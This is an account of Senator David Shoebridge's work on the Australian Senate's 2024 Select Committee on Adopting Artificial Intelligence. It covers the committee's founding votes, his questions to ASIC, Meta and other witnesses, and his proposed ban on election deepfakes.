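# David Shoebridge on the Australian Senate's 2024 Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence

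## How the committee was set up and Shoebridge's place on it, March to May 2024

The Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, created the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024 to report on what the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for the country. A select committee is set up for one inquiry and ends when it has reported. This one received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings between May and September 2024. It tabled an interim report on elections in October and a final report in November. Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator for New South Wales, chaired the committee, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair.

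Shoebridge also represents New South Wales. He entered the Senate in July 2022 after more than a decade in the state's upper house, and was the Greens' spokesperson on digital rights, justice and defence. The Labor government had no majority in the Senate, so it usually needed the eleven Greens and a few other senators to pass anything resisted by the opposition, the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties.

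### The motion that failed

The government already had its own work on AI under way. Its June 2023 discussion paper found that Australians were slower to adopt AI than people elsewhere, partly because they did not trust it. On 17 January 2024 the government released an interim response to the consultation that followed. According to a client summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024), the government concluded that existing law did not deal well enough with the risks of AI, especially in high-risk uses and the most advanced models, and did too little to prevent harm before it happened. The government would therefore consider binding duties, or "guardrails", for those who develop or use high-risk systems, but it still had to decide what counted as high risk.

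On 18 March, James McGrath, a Coalition senator from Queensland, moved for parliament to hold its own inquiry through a joint select committee, which has members from both houses. According to the Senate transcript republished by OpenAustralia (2024), the committee's eight members would report by 29 November on a long list of subjects, including jobs, financial markets, defence, cybersecurity, misinformation, privacy, copyright and health. The government and the opposition would have three members each, and the minor parties and independents would have one senator and one member of the lower house. The chair would come from the opposition and the deputy chair from the government.

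Carol Brown gave Labor's reasons in a short statement. She told the Senate that work was going on across government, that the proposed inquiry was broad, and that there were "more targeted vehicles" for looking at the subject. No Greens senator spoke before the vote. The motion got 26 votes and failed. The *Voting Record* of David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, lists him as abstaining.

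In a press release the same day, *Labor & Greens Reject Inquiry Into Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2024) accused both parties of choosing to "stick their head in a bucket of sand", but both voted for an inquiry eight days later. His plan offered the Greens little. It reserved no seat for them, so they would have had to compete with every other minor party and independent for a single Senate place, and they could not have held either office. That may be why they voted against it, but this is an inference from the motion's text, and Shoebridge did not speak on the motion in the chamber that afternoon.

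### The motion that passed

On 26 March a Labor whip, Anne Urquhart, moved a new motion at the request of senators Tim Ayres of Labor, Shoebridge and David Pocock. The technology column in SmartCompany, a business news site, names the same three (it spells Ayres "Ayers"), though its opening lines attribute the proposal to Pocock alone. The transcript for the day, also from OpenAustralia (2024), confirms that all three sponsored the motion but does not show who wrote which part of it.

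The committee was of the Senate only, so it did not need the lower house's agreement, as McGrath's would have. It had six seats: two for the government, two for the opposition, one for the Greens, and one for the other minor parties and independents. The chair had to be a government member. The deputy chair had to be either the Greens' member or the one from the minor parties and independents, which in practice meant Shoebridge or Pocock, two of the motion's three sponsors. Ayres did not take a seat.

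McGrath moved an amendment with two parts. One would have added national security and "any related matters" to the inquiry's subjects. The other would have moved the deputy chair's post from the crossbench (the senators outside the two main blocs) to the opposition. The Senate rejected the amendment by 31 votes to 28. Senators voted on both parts at once, and the Greens had something to lose if the deputy chair's post moved, so the result is poor evidence that Labor or the Greens objected to studying national security.

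McGrath then complained in a one-minute statement that the Coalition had negotiated with Labor before its own motion, that Labor and the Greens had refused it, and that "something happened over the weekend". He called the result partisan, and the President of the Senate made him withdraw part of his statement. He had some grounds for the complaint, because Brown had objected to a broad inquiry and the one Labor now sponsored was not much narrower. The two plans differed most clearly in who would run the committee.

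The main motion passed by 33 votes to 26. Jacqui Lambie and Tammy Tyrrell, two crossbenchers from Tasmania, had supported McGrath's amendment but still voted for the committee. All eleven Greens voted for it. Without them it would have failed by 22 to 26, so Labor needed their votes to set up this committee against the Coalition. This is the strongest evidence that the Greens influenced the committee's founding, though that influence came from all eleven votes and only in part from Shoebridge.

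### What the committee had to study

The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* list seven subjects:

- (a) recent trends in AI, above all in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content;
- (b) risks and harms, with bias, discrimination and error given as examples;
- (c) how other countries were trying to reduce the risks;
- (d) uses of AI that could help citizens, the environment or the economy, for instance in health care or in managing the climate;
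- (e) ways to build a responsible AI industry in Australia;
- (f) threats from generative AI to democracy and to trust in institutions;
- (g) the technology's own effects on the environment, and how to limit them.

Items (b), (f) and (g) match issues the Greens campaign on, but that does not show they came from Shoebridge. McGrath's rejected list had also included democratic institutions and a general heading for risks. Of the three subjects, only the environment was missing from McGrath's list, and David Pocock, whose name was also on the motion, had campaigned on climate too. Some of McGrath's subjects, including privacy, copyright and defence, no longer had separate headings.

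The terms of reference were loose enough for the committee to include automated decision-making in its subject, as it did in the opening chapter of its final report, the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* (2024). The chapter defines this as the use of automated systems in any part of a decision, from gathering facts to making the final ruling, whether or not AI is involved. The definition would cover a government computer program that applies fixed rules to a welfare claim.

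The committee asked for written submissions by 10 May and had until 19 September to report. It held its first hearing in Canberra on 20 May and its second in Sydney the next day. On 17 September the Senate moved the reporting deadline to 26 November so that the committee could examine the effect of generative AI on the United States election.

### Six votes

The Parliament of Australia's *Members* page lists the committee's members. Labor had Sheldon and Fatima Payman of Western Australia. Payman left the party on 4 July 2024, and Lisa Darmanin of Victoria replaced her on the committee that day, so Labor kept its two votes. McGrath and Linda Reynolds, a Western Australian Liberal, sat for the Coalition. Shoebridge and David Pocock had one vote each. Varun Ghosh, another Labor senator from Western Australia, was a participating member, who could question witnesses and join the committee's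 private discussions but not vote.

In the full Senate a tied vote fails, because the constitution gives the President an ordinary vote and no second one. The committee worked differently. Under the founding resolution, whoever was in the chair had a casting vote, on top of an ordinary one, whenever the numbers were equal. With Sheldon in the chair, all six members voting and each party voting together, the possible splits came out like this:

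| Voting together | Against | Count | Which side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor, Shoebridge, Pocock | Coalition | 4–2 | Labor's |
| Labor, Shoebridge | Coalition, Pocock | 3–3 | Labor's, on the casting vote |
| Labor, Pocock | Coalition, Shoebridge | 3–3 | Labor's, on the casting vote |
| Labor, Coalition | Shoebridge, Pocock | 4–2 | Labor's |
| Coalition, Shoebridge, Pocock | Labor | 4–2 | Labor lost |

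Labor needed only one partner to win a vote, and had several to choose from. Shoebridge's vote mattered most when Pocock sided with the Coalition, because Labor then could not win without him. At other times Labor could do without it. To carry anything against Labor's wishes, Shoebridge needed Pocock and both Coalition members, an unlikely alliance on most questions of regulation. Where the committee's majority reports match something Shoebridge had asked for, Labor had almost certainly agreed to it too.

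### What a deputy chair can do

Being deputy chair added little to this. A deputy chair runs a meeting when the chair is away or the post is vacant, and otherwise has one vote, like every other member. The powers to summon witnesses and demand documents belonged to the committee as a whole. Under the Senate's standing orders the chair prepares the draft report, so Sheldon prepared the text that members argued over.

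The office could have mattered more if Sheldon had missed a meeting. An absent member could name a participating member as a substitute, so Ghosh could have voted in Sheldon's place. There would still have been six votes, but Shoebridge would have been in the chair, with the casting vote. With the Coalition's two votes and his own, he could then have beaten Labor and Pocock at that meeting.

Two ordinary tools, which every other member also had, were more useful to him. One is the question on notice, which a witness answers later in writing, either because the senator asked it in writing or because the witness could not answer at the hearing. Senators can use it to make a company or department find a figure it does not have to hand, and the committee normally publishes the reply.

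The other is the right to attach a statement to a report. Members who reject all or part of a report can add a dissenting report. Those who broadly accept it but want to go further, or to raise something it left out, can attach additional comments. Neither needs a majority, so a senator with one vote in six can always publish his own recommendations alongside the committee's. The committee has not adopted his recommendations, however, and a government can respond only to the majority's.

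The labels are not always exact. The Coalition's statement on the interim report is titled *Dissenting report*, but McGrath and Reynolds describe it in the text as "additional comments". On the final report, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024), the two Coalition members dissented, while the Greens and Pocock each added comments.

### The government's guardrails paper

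On 5 September 2024, six days before the committee's last hearing, the government followed up the binding duties it had raised in January. The industry and science minister, Ed Husic, released a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The opposition was unimpressed, and the NSW Liberals' *Labor continues its go slow approach to AI* (2024) called it "yet another discussion paper", seven months after the government had announced an expert advisory group on AI.

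The paper proposed ten guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. These organisations would have to test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards, keep records that outsiders could check, make sure a person could step in, tell people when AI was making decisions about them, and give those people a way to challenge the result. High-risk AI fell into two categories. AI with a known purpose, such as sorting job applications, would be judged by how badly its use could harm people's rights, health or safety, or society more widely. The other category was advanced general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses for anyone to foresee all the dangers. The paper suggested applying the guardrails to these models whatever their use.

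It then set out three ways to put the guardrails into law.

Option 1 was to write them into existing laws, one field at a time. Medical device rules would change for medical AI, consumer law for consumer products, and so on. Businesses would keep dealing with the regulators they already knew. But the work would be slow, the duties could differ between fields, and any use of AI that no existing law covered would stay uncovered.

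Option 2 was a framework law. Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in a single act, then amend other laws so that existing regulators could enforce them. The definitions would be the same everywhere, but regulators could enforce the guardrails only where those other laws applied.

Option 3 was a single AI act for the whole economy, containing the definitions, guardrails and penalties, with a new regulator to enforce them. The European Union had just taken a similar course with its own AI Act. Such a law applies to a high-risk system whichever industry uses it, so it closes the gaps that the other two options leave. But a bank or hospital using AI could have to answer to both its usual regulator and the new one for the same system, and parliament would have to decide which rule prevailed when the two conflicted.

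The paper asked for comments on all three options and did not commit the government to any of them. The committee chose what was in substance Option 3. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported that the committee's main recommendation in November was a new law for high-risk AI across the whole economy.

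## Shoebridge's questions at the hearings, May to September 2024

The committee held six hearings, on 20 and 21 May, 16 and 17 July, 16 August and 11 September 2024. It received 245 public submissions and heard from researchers, unions, doctors, government departments and technology companies. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* page lists 59 written answers to questions on notice, each with a short title, the date and the name of the senator who asked.

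### Who asked for what

The list below is sorted by senator. Five of the documents contain answers to more than one senator and count once for each, so the totals add up to more than 59.

| Senator | Documents | From questions at hearings | From written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoebridge (Greens) | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Pocock (independent) | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Sheldon (Labor, chair) | 12 | 5 | 7 |
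| Ghosh (Labor) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Darmanin (Labor) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| McGrath (Coalition) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Payman (Labor) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shoebridge has the most sets of answers, with 22. He shares three of them with other senators: Adobe's with Sheldon, one from the corporate regulator with Pocock, and Meta's with Darmanin, McGrath and Ghosh.

The table counts documents, not questions, and does not measure what the questions achieved. One document may answer a single question or dozens. In one written list, Sheldon asked Google about 28 of its products and services, so his 12 documents could easily hold more questions than Shoebridge's 22. The table also leaves out every question that a witness answered in the room, including the one for which the press quoted Shoebridge most.

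The sources of Shoebridge's 22 documents are a guide to his interests. Thirteen came from government bodies: five from the Attorney-General's Department, four from the national science agency CSIRO, two from the corporate regulator, and one each from the industry department and Parks Australia. Only four came from technology companies.

### Laws abroad and AI safety

At the first hearing, Shoebridge asked the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics about South Korea's ban on deepfake images and voices in elections. A deepfake is video, an image or audio generated or altered by AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Kate Chaney's *Democracy at risk* (2024), a summary of a news article from two days after the hearing, also mentions the South Korean law. Chaney, an independent member of the lower house, and Pocock had written to ministers since the hearing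 about the threat to Australian democracy. Shoebridge returned to the idea of a ban in October, when the committee reported on elections.

He put his other questions about foreign law to two groups that work on AI safety. Good Ancestors Policy is a charity that develops and promotes policy on long-term problems, and Harmony Intelligence is a technology startup. Their chief executives, Greg Sadler and Soroush Pour, both appear in a media release by Australians for AI Safety (2024), a campaign for which Sadler was the spokesperson. According to Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* page, the charity's submission dealt with misuse of AI and loss of human control over it. The submission proposed an Australian AI safety institute to test advanced systems, fund research on their safety and work with similar bodies overseas. It also proposed that suppliers of synthetic DNA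 screen orders for dangerous sequences.

At the hearing on 16 August, Shoebridge asked about dealing with government on safety issues that span several policy areas. He also asked for a legal comparison of how the Canadian and European AI acts would work if Australia adopted them. Pocock asked how to fund and organise a safety institute and how to regulate deepfakes, and Sheldon asked about participation in the workplace.

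The European Union's act had come into force on 1 August, while Canada's was still a bill that its House of Commons had been considering since 2022. Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the final report, describes both as regulating AI by level of risk. The European act bans a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour, and puts legal duties on high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It leaves most other uses alone. The Canadian bill would have required "high-impact" systems to meet safety and human rights standards and made reckless use of AI a crime. Shoebridge's question was well timed, because the government listed a single AI act among its options less than three weeks later. But the committee took its account of the two acts from other evidence, so there is no sign that the comparison he asked for shaped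 that part of the report.

The committee did cite a written reply to Shoebridge from the Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group he had questioned on 21 May, in the same chapter. It used the reply to show that international bodies and industry treat transparency as a key principle, and to define transparency as being able to see the data, algorithms and computations behind a system's behaviour. It also used the reply to describe Singapore's draft framework for generative AI, which covers labelling where content comes from. None of this was contentious. The reply was the only one of the 22 documents answering Shoebridge that the committee cited in the chapter, compared with five answering Sheldon.

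Shoebridge also followed up with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches responsible AI. Its chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, gave evidence for 45 minutes in May, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024). Shoebridge's question on notice was about assessing risk and evaluating systems. Any law based on risk depends on this work, because someone has to decide how dangerous a system is before the right duties can apply. Sheldon asked the same witness about the decline of Australian AI.

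### Public science and the government's own AI

At the first hearing, Shoebridge asked CSIRO about its ethical framework for AI, standards for the short to medium term, and its capacity to develop the technology. In July he asked about funding to replace Setonix, a supercomputer in Perth that Australian researchers share. Training large models takes a great deal of computing power, so a country that wants to build its own must have or rent such machines. Pocock, pursuing the same problem, had asked another witness what it would cost to build "sovereign" foundation models, large general-purpose models under Australian control.

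Shoebridge asked Parks Australia for information on Healthy Country AI, a project that uses drones and AI to help Indigenous rangers manage land in Kakadu National Park. The request is one of the few items on the list about using AI to benefit the environment, a subject in the committee's terms of reference.

He was also interested in how government bodies used AI. On 21 May, officials from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, described their trial of a language model for summarising documents. FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reported that the model and ASIC staff had summarised the same 50 or so submissions to another parliamentary inquiry, into consulting firms. Senior staff then compared the two sets of summaries blind. ASIC's digital lead, Graham Jefferson, told senators that the model's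 summaries were generic and missed the nuance in how submissions had referred to ASIC. Its chair, Joe Longo, called them "bland".

The officials had described the result in general terms but had not given the figures. Shoebridge and Pocock pressed them, and ASIC agreed to provide the report, which the committee received on 5 July. *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI* (Johnson, 2024) reported that the human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 (81 per cent) and the model's scored 35 (47 per cent). ASIC's assessors thought that using the model could create more work, because people would have to check its facts. *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age, 2024) added that Amazon's cloud computing arm ran the five-week trial in January and February, using Meta's Llama 2 model.

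The figures spread widely as evidence that people summarise better than AI, but the trial could not support that claim because it tested only one model on one task. The report predicted that newer models would do better, and they have, so the scores are no guide to what AI can do in 2026. The question still worked as parliamentary scrutiny, because two senators got a regulator to release the numbers behind an experiment it had decided not to continue.

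Shoebridge followed AMICA more closely than any other tool. It is an online service that helps separating couples divide their property and agree on the care of their children. Three of his five documents from the Attorney-General's Department are about it. They cover its partnership with the technology firm Portable and where it stored people's data; its role in parenting and property disputes; and the department's contact with the service and the timetable for its roll-out. Ghosh asked about AMICA's role in giving legal advice, and Pocock asked the government's digital agency about the agency's involvement with it.

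Asking about tools one at a time made sense because the government had no full list of them. The Attorney-General's Department told the committee that it had not yet done a comprehensive audit of automated decision-making across the federal government. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, another chapter of the final report, includes this evidence but does not name the senator who asked about it.

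### Waiting for privacy law and AI rules

The government started a review of the Privacy Act in October 2020 and responded to it in September 2023. The Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, then said that new legislation would come in August 2024. The legislation had not come when his department appeared before the committee on 16 August. Shoebridge asked about the drafting and whom the department had consulted on a privacy code to protect children online. Pocock asked for the names of everyone it had consulted on the wider changes, and four days later submitted a further written question about its meetings.

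The industry department, which was preparing the guardrails for high-risk AI, also had to send Shoebridge an answer after the hearing. The answer appears on parliament's list as "Time frame commitment", so he had probably asked when the government would act. It arrived on 24 September, more than five weeks after the hearing and nearly three weeks after the government published its guardrails paper. The reply on the children's code arrived the same day. The two AI safety groups had taken only two weeks to send their answers, which included a legal comparison.

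### Google, Microsoft and Adobe

Shoebridge was less prominent in reports of the August hearing with the technology companies. Jones's *Google rep denies using AI for live Senate responses* described questions from Pocock and Sheldon. After a voice that sounded like Google's digital assistant interrupted a Google witness, Lucinda Longcroft, Pocock asked whether AI was helping with the answers. Longcroft said it was not. Sheldon tried to get her to concede that Google dominated internet search in Australia, and Pocock put its share at about 94 per cent.

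Google and Microsoft each sent Shoebridge a document titled "various answers", which doesn't indicate the subjects. Adobe's title is more specific. In July he and Sheldon had questioned the company, which makes image-editing software and an AI image generator, about the licensing of images and the regulation of deepfakes. No document on the list answers a question from him to Amazon. A senator called Amazon's treatment of voice actors "reprehensible", but InDaily's *Amazon wants AI-voice audiobooks and copyright law change* (2024) did not name the senator.

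The final report quotes some of the evidence on training data from the official transcript, again without naming the senators. Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, said Google did not train models on Cloud and Workspace customers' data without their agreement. Asked about Gmail and Google Books, she replied that the models learned from "publicly available information from the web". Her answer did not address Gmail directly, though it could mean that Google did not train on private email. Sheldon followed up in writing with his list of 28 products, and Google gave much the same reply.

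### The Meta hearing

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave evidence on 11 September. Parliament's list places the senators' oral questions to the company at the August hearing, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Regan (2024), in *Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to front Senate AI inquiry*, published on the morning of 16 August, expected Meta to appear that day, but Jones's report on the hearing named the other three companies and not Meta. Muscat (2024), in *Meta admits to collecting Australians’ data*, dated 11 September, placed Meta's evidence at the sixth hearing. Meta sent its written answers on 18 September, a week after the sixth hearing, which also fits the later date.

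The main witness was Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy policy director. *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024), published by the ABC, the national broadcaster, gives the fullest chronological account. Sheldon asked whether Meta had trained its AI on Australians' posts going back to 2007. Claybaugh answered, "we have not done that".

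Shoebridge challenged her at once. He said that "unless you have consciously set those posts to private since 2007", Meta had decided to scrape (automatically copy) all the photos and text from every public post on Instagram or Facebook, and asked her whether that was the reality. She replied, "Correct."

Meta did not claim to have used every Australian post, so Claybaugh may have been denying a broader claim than Sheldon meant to make. Shoebridge's question covered only public posts, so she could not say no to it on that ground. She may also simply have made a mistake the first time. There is less evidence for the denial than for the admission. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, and Brookes, in *Meta admits scraping Australian users’ posts to train AI*, both reported "Correct" but not the denial.

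Claybaugh had said that Meta did not use data from the accounts of people under 18. Sheldon then asked about public photos of his children on his own account, and she acknowledged that Meta would use those. She could not say whether it also used posts that people had made as children and left public after turning 18.

Sheldon also objected that Australians, unlike users in the European Union, could not refuse. Claybaugh replied that Meta offered the European option in response to "a very specific legal framework" and was not offering the same in Australia. Shoebridge asked whether Meta would follow the same privacy controls as Europe's if Australia passed them, and she said it would comply. He also argued that people who left a post public years ago could not have agreed to a use they had no reason to foresee. Claybaugh said that whether this raised an ethical problem was "a subjective determination".

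In Meta's defence, it used only posts from adults' accounts that users had chosen to make public, and Claybaugh said it filtered out personal information. Users could also set their posts to private. She argued that a large, representative body of data made the models more useful and less biased, and her colleague Simon Milner told senators that more local data would help with bias. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos* that Milner conceded the company's 20,000-word privacy policy was onerous, but said that asking people to opt in every time would be "extremely annoying" for most of them. Claybaugh also described the law in Europe as unsettled, and Meta had paused the launch of its AI products there.

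The weakest part of this case was consent. Choosing in 2007 to let strangers see a holiday photo is not the same as choosing to let a company train AI on it. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it* that making old posts private could stop future scraping but could not undo Meta's earlier use of them.

Much of what Claybaugh confirmed was already public. Meta had said in 2023 that it trained its generative AI on publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and text, and Information Age noted that these included Australians' posts. In June 2024 the Australian privacy regulator had asked Meta for a meeting about its AI products. The hearing added a plain admission to a parliamentary committee of how far back the practice went and that it applied by default. Sheldon's questions also brought out the use of photos of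 children and the lack of an Australian opt-out. None of this showed that Meta had broken Australian law, and the senators objected largely to the law allowing the practice.

Shoebridge also asked Meta that day about CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used to track misinformation and extremism on Facebook and Instagram until the company closed it. Milner would not explain how it had worked or why Meta had shut it down, and took both questions on notice. Pocock had posted deepfake videos on Meta's platforms the weekend before to draw attention to weak rules on political advertising. He asked how seriously the company took elections, and when he heard that its Australian policy team had "around four people", he called this "a bit of a joke".

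Afterwards Shoebridge told the ABC that Australians' data would have been protected if Australia had Europe's laws. Claybaugh had agreed only that Meta would comply with such laws. The option she described let Europeans object to the use of their posts, so Australians would still have had to know about it and use it to be protected.

Sheldon sent Meta more questions on 27 September. The committee cited Meta's written answers to him, not the exchange with Shoebridge, when it reported that the company had used public posts since 2007. Those answers did not make clear whether Meta also trained its models on private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp.

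## The interim report on elections and his proposed deepfake ban, October 2024

### The electoral commissioner's evidence

Tom Rogers, the head of the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), appeared at the committee's first hearing on 20 May 2024. Deceptive AI material had already turned up in elections in the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan and India. He told senators that Australian voters should "expect things like that to occur at the next election", according to InDaily's *AI warning for next federal election* (2024). In the AEC's *Opening Statement* (2024), he said that the AEC had neither the legal powers nor the technical means to deal with false AI content about the voting process, such as where to vote or how to fill in a ballot paper.

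Rogers had even weaker powers over political content. *Chapter 2*, the main chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's interim report, describes two relevant sections of the Commonwealth Electoral Act. Section 321D requires election material to carry an authorisation, a notice naming who is responsible for it, but does not regulate what the material says. Section 329 forbids material likely to mislead people about casting their vote, and the courts have read it narrowly. A fake video giving the wrong polling date could breach section 329. A fake video of a party leader announcing a policy she never held would breach neither section if it carried the notice, and the leader would have to go to court herself. "If it's authorised, it's currently lawful", Rogers said in The Canberra Times' *AEC powerless to stop deepfake calls*.

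Rogers suggested compulsory labels for AI-generated election material, a campaign to teach people how to judge what they see online, and voluntary codes of conduct for parties. He thought a blanket ban on AI in campaigns would be "very, very hard to enforce", and pointed out that AI had harmless uses such as translating a candidate's message. He also did not want the AEC to rule on the truth of political claims, because he saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality". His evidence backed Shoebridge's view that the law had a gap, but offered little support for a ban.

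### "Steal the next Federal election"

In September, the Senate extended the inquiry by almost ten weeks so the committee could study the American election in November. The committee planned to report separately on elections first. On 20 September, as Wang reported in *Warning* (2024), Shoebridge said that everyone who cared about democracy should worry about deepfakes "being used to steal the next Federal election". He wanted the AEC to have more powers to prevent deceptive content, though Rogers had told the committee in May that the AEC did not want to police political claims.

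Sheldon replied in the same article that laws on political deepfakes needed careful thought, wide consultation and "broad support across the political spectrum". Muscat (2024) quoted the same words from him five days later in *Australian AI inquiry delayed by US election*. In October the committee used much the same language to explain why it would not recommend a quick ban. Sheldon was responsible for the draft, so Labor had probably settled its position before the members argued over the text. Asking for broad support also nearly gave the Coalition a veto.

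### The five recommendations

The final report gives the interim report's tabling date as 10 October 2023, but the committee was not created until more than five months later, so the year should be 2024. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election*, wrote for the news agency AAP that the report came out on a Friday, and the Fijian broadcaster FBC News (2024) dated its copy of the story Friday 11 October 2024. The committee's own day and month are more reliable, which puts the tabling on Thursday 10 October 2024.

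The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Interim report* (2024) has five recommendations:

1. Before the next federal election, the government should bring in voluntary codes for watermarking AI-generated content (embedding a signal that identifies it) and for credentialling it (attaching a record of where it came from).
2. The government should review possible laws on political deepfakes, including mandatory codes for AI developers and social media platforms and a ban during election periods. Legislation should follow before the election of the 49th Parliament.
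3. Any such laws should fit with the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, the government's misinformation bill and its planned laws on truth in political advertising.
4. The mandatory guardrails should also apply to AI used in elections and politics.
5. The government should look at ways to improve people's understanding of AI, including that of parliamentarians.

The second recommendation allowed the government to leave deepfakes legal at the 2025 election, which would choose the 48th Parliament, and legislate before the next one. Information Age's *Misinformation in federal election a near certainty* correctly gave 2028 as the latest year for that next election, while AAP wrote 2029.

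The committee's reasoning favoured a ban more than its recommendations did. It called attempts at AI disinformation in the 2025 campaign a "near certainty", accepted that legislation could work, and doubted that voluntary codes would be enough in the end. But it thought there was too little time to design, consult on and pass a law. It also wanted to know how a ban would protect satire, whether it would survive a constitutional challenge, and who would enforce it if the AEC was unwilling.

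### What Shoebridge proposed

Shoebridge, in *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, described an amendment he had offered and the committee had not accepted. It was an amendment to the report, so even if it had succeeded the government could have ignored it. He proposed a ban with these terms:

- It would start when the writs, the formal orders to hold an election, were issued, and end the day after polling.
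- It would cover "unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates".
- It would exempt parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings, in line with existing exceptions in the Copyright Act.
- It would expire when the new parliament began.

The writs for the 2025 election were issued on 31 March and Australians voted on 3 May, so the ban would have run from 31 March to 4 May, or 35 days. The law would have remained in force until the new parliament opened on 22 July, but it would have prohibited nothing after 4 May. South Korea's ban, which Shoebridge had asked about in May 2024, covered the 90 days before a vote. A 90-day ban in Australia would have started on 2 February and covered material from the long unofficial campaign before the writs.

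The word "unauthorised" in Shoebridge's proposed ban is the one most likely to cause confusion. He complained that a deepfake of the Prime Minister would be legal if "properly authorised under the Electoral Act", meaning that it carried a notice naming whoever was responsible for the advertisement. A ban using the word in that sense would have achieved almost nothing, because leaving out the notice was already an offence, and a party could have legally published a fake video of an opponent by putting its own name on it. He must have meant videos made without the consent of the candidate shown. On that reading, the candidate could still use AI to deliver a speech in another language, one of the uses Rogers wanted to protect. A bill would have had to make this meaning explicit and specify whether someone counted as a candidate before nominations closed.

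### Would the ban have worked?

Shoebridge admitted that legislating in time would be "a challenge", but parliament had nearly six months between the interim report and the date the election writs were issued. South Korea changed its law in December 2023 for an election on 10 April 2024. The New South Wales parliament later passed a deepfake ban in nine days, from 17 to 26 March 2026 (Roth and Gotsis, 2026, *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, a paper by that parliament's research service). The next state election was a year away, so officials had more time to prepare. A federal law was possible by March 2025, but passing it by then would have left little time to consult or to work out enforcement.

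Enforcement was the weakest part of the plan. Shoebridge named no penalty or enforcing body. The Electoral Act already lets candidates as well as the AEC ask a court for an injunction, so a candidate could have acted without the AEC judging anyone's politics. Deciding whether a candidate said something is also easier than deciding whether a political claim is true, although a court would still have had to decide what counted as satire or fair criticism. An injunction works against a rival party, but not against an anonymous account overseas or a video that other people keep uploading. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told the committee that South Korea had also funded its regulator and worked closely with social media companies to remove deepfakes quickly. Local media reported that 388 were taken down.

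The ban would also not have covered audio. The committee had heard about a robocall in January 2024 that seemed to use a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. In Slovakia, a fake audio recording in September 2023 appeared to capture a party leader discussing how to rig an election. Information Age's *Election deepfake risks need perspective AEC says* reported that a Microsoft executive later described voice deepfakes as the most convincing and hardest to detect of the AI fakes in the 2024 elections. Shoebridge could have fixed this by adding audio and images to his definition, as New South Wales did.

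The constitutional question was harder to settle in advance. The High Court has found that the Australian constitution implies a freedom of political communication, and it can strike down laws that breach that freedom. Roth and Gotsis explain that a law that burdens political communication must have a legitimate purpose and be "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to it. In 2013 the court struck down a New South Wales rule that let only enrolled voters make political donations, because the rule was broad and not clearly aimed at corruption.

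Shoebridge's ban would have restricted political speech, but stopping voters from being deceived is probably a legitimate purpose. The short period, the limit to candidates and the exemptions would have helped to defend the ban in court. An opponent could have argued that a clear label would stop most of the deception with less restriction on speech. New South Wales went further than Shoebridge in one respect, because its law exempted cartoons and animated drawings but not satire in general. The state opposition argued that the law breached the implied freedom of political communication, and wanted an extra defence of substantial truth or fair comment. The government did not support that defence.

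The satire exemption could have left many political deepfakes legal. Roth and Gotsis cite a 2025 study of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, in which Walker and colleagues classed about 22 per cent as potentially deceptive. The rest relied on things like humour, emotion or cultural references, but some of these, such as pictures glorifying a politician, would not count as satire. The study therefore can't be used to work out what share Shoebridge's ban would have caught, though it does suggest that a ban aimed at deception should be narrow.

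### The other senators

McGrath and Reynolds, the two Coalition members, welcomed a review of possible laws but would not support a rushed law, especially if it restricted speech. They strongly opposed the third recommendation because it tied deepfake laws to the misinformation bill and to truth in political advertising. They thought the public should judge political claims, and warned that "the cure will be worse than the disease" if the government hurried. They put off taking a final position on voluntary codes and electoral guardrails until after the American election, and asked for the opposition to have a say in designing any AI education programme.

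Their argument works better against truth-in-advertising laws than against Shoebridge's ban, because whether a candidate spoke the words in a video is usually a matter of fact rather than opinion, unlike whether a tax policy will hurt families. Their objection to haste did apply to his ban, so Labor and the Coalition agreed that there should be no ban before the 2025 election. Together they held four of the committee's six votes, enough to defeat Shoebridge even if Pocock supported him.

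Pocock wanted to move as fast as Shoebridge but ban much more. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* proposed prohibiting all generative AI content, including voice clones, in election material before the 2025 election. Pocock wrote that Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could hold one more while it worked out better rules. He also wanted mandatory codes, truth in political advertising laws, and a duty on parties to disclose how they collected and used personal data. His ban would have closed the audio gap, but it would also have caught harmless translations and been harder to defend in the High Court. Rogers's objection to a blanket ban applies much more to Pocock's plan than to Shoebridge's.

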